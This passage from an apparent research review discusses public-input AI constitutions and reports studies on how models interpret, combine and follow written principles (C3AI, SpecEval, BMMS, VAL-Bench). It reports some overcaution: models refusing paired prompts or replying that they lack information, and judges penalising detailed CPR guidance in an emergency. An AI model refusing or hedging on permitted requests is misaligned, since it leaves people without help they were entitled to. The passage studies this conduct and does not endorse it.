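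The first two rewrites work partly by requiring less. A pasta recipe, for example, satisfies a rule against condoning torture but not a rule that requires opposing it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but someone who wanted chatbots to speak out against cruelty would have lost that requirement. He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee that the new wording matches what the rule's makers intended. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the panel to approve the new wording.

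Courts can also consult the records of a law's passage when its text is unclear, and He and colleagues point out that AI constitutions have no similar records. This is an argument for deliberation over simple voting, because a model would learn more about a rule's purpose from an assembly's report, with its reasons and any minority report, than from a Polis statement and its percentage of agreement.

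### Two meanings of 73% agreement

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies constitutions that language models inferred from people's choices between chatbot answers. It reports two results of about 73%, which are easy to confuse.

The same principles can lead to different answers depending on how a model combines them and how it interprets each one. In one comparison, a model either read the whole constitution and chose an answer, or applied each principle separately and took the majority answer. The two procedures chose the same answer 73% of the time, rising to 78% after the researchers improved the principles. Interpretations of a single principle also varied. When two different models both treated a principle as relevant, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, while one model given the same question twice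 did so about 81% of the time.

Neither result is impressive, since a coin toss would give 50%, but much of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each one. Two models this inconsistent would agree only 81% of the time even if their usual verdicts were identical. If every comparison is equally noisy, the two percentages imply that the models' usual verdicts differ in about one comparison in eight. A developer can reduce the inconsistency by asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict, but this would not remove the difference in usual verdicts, which depends on the developer's choice of model.

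The result on combining principles reflects the fact that they are not ranked. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Being accurate, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety are all reasonable aims, but each could favour a different answer. They compared how people and models prioritised principles in two collections of safety judgments, and found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from the human raters. Reward models trained on the human choices could come close to human priorities, but these priorities did not reliably carry over to language models trained with those reward models. The human raters also often went against principles for no apparent reason, so their choices are not a gold standard.

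Disagreement between models can at least show a developer where a specification needs work. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers gave 12 models more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. The models broke the written specification 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. A convener could take a few dozen of these scenarios to a panel and ask what it had meant by the principles it agreed.

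### Do trained models follow the principles?

A trained model must act on a principle as well as read it consistently. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, examined how wording affects both steps. They first had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose between pairs of answers according to 185 principles, and compared its choices with people's choices. The choices matched 58% of the time on average. Positively worded principles ("choose the response that is most reliable") had 27% higher odds of a match than negatively worded ones, a difference of about six percentage points.

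They then trained a similar model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and had Llama-3-8B compare the model's answers from before and after the training. This time the pattern reversed, as eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negatively worded and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positively worded. Over all 58 principles, the trained model's answers won only 45.5% of the comparisons, so by this measure the training made it slightly worse at following those principles, although it did better on separate safety tests.

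Wording may not be the cause. The test used requests designed to check for harmful answers, which favours principles about caution over principles about friendliness. Also, four of the ten most successful principles were versions of one idea about cultural sensitivity. Training one model on "be reliable" and another on "don't be unreliable" would better isolate the effect of wording. If wording does have an effect, it matters for public input, because the public constitution described good behaviour, rather than behaviour to avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

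Larger commercial models also depart from their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six companies, using 20 test prompts for each rule. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published a document that the researchers counted as a specification, so they tested the other companies' models against these three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. The paper gives two figures, 74% and 79%, for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules. The researchers chose prompts that varied in how severely they tested each rule, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Gemini's score is harder to interpret because Google's rules were written in 2022 for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

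Some of the failures came from conflicting rules. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them down for giving detailed instructions. A panel that had agreed on "prevent imminent harm" would presumably have approved of those answers.

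Scores of this kind depend heavily on which model acts as judge. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested eight models from four providers against OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's Constitution and other rulebooks, then had two more models re-score the same answers. The models' ranking stayed the same, but a single model's score varied by up to 0.22 between judges on a 0-to-1 scale. That is slightly more than the gap between Anthropic and Google in the earlier audit.

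Rhodes and Singer also checked whether models follow their own developer's document better than other companies' models do. After adjusting for how hard each document is to follow, they found no clear advantage. Much of what looks like obedience to a constitution may therefore be good behaviour that most commercial models share. This would fit the earlier finding that models trained on the public's constitution scored much like those trained on Anthropic's.

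### Keeping one position when the question changes

A model that had absorbed a panel's values should express them however a user phrases the question. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested this kind of consistency with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from controversies described on Wikipedia. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are necessary for development. Another model rated whether the two answers took compatible positions, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

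Three recent Claude models scored between 66 and 69, while two versions of GPT-5 scored 19 and 26. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, because refusing both prompts earns full marks and refusing one earns half. But their figures suggest refusals explain little of this gap. Claude Sonnet 4 refused at least one prompt in only 11% of pairs, and leaving those pairs out would change its score by less than a point. In about a third of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 replied at least once that it had too little information, which it was much more likely to do than GPT-5.

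A model with stable values could still get a low score. A student preparing for a debate may want the best case for each side, and a panel might well want a chatbot to provide it. The prompts asked what "you believe", so a model that argued both sides was at least misleading about having a belief, but it may have treated the request as a writing exercise. A developer would need to know which behaviour the panel wanted before deciding whether 19 was a bad score.

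### Is the panel or the model the larger source of variation?

No study appears to directly compare the consistency of people with that of models used as training judges. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Cheung and colleagues, who found language models far more sensitive than people to the framing of moral dilemmas. But those models gave their own answers, whereas a training judge applies somebody else's principle. The consistency figures also come from different tasks. Ten people repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot answers after three days, and Clifford's models repeated 81% of theirs, but only the models had a written principle to apply.

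Where the instability comes from probably depends on how specific the principle is. Almost any panel would endorse broad principles like honesty or respect, so most of the variation is likely to come from how the model interprets them. A rule that chatbots may write erotica for adults who ask for it leaves less to interpret, but a different panel could easily reject it. Making a principle more specific may therefore reduce variation in the model's interpretation but increase disagreement among the public, which a vote can at least reveal.

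A developer could run one experiment to measure how much verdicts depend on the panel that wrote the constitution and how much they depend on the model that applies it. Two panels would each write a constitution, and three models would apply each constitution to the same 500 cases several times. The developer would then count how often the verdict changed between panels, between models, and between repeated runs of the same model. Members of both panels should also judge a sample of the cases. If the members agreed with each other and the models didn't, the developer would need a better model to judge the cases. If the members disagreed as much as the models, they had agreed only on the wording, and the developer should ask them to discuss the cases before training on the constitution.
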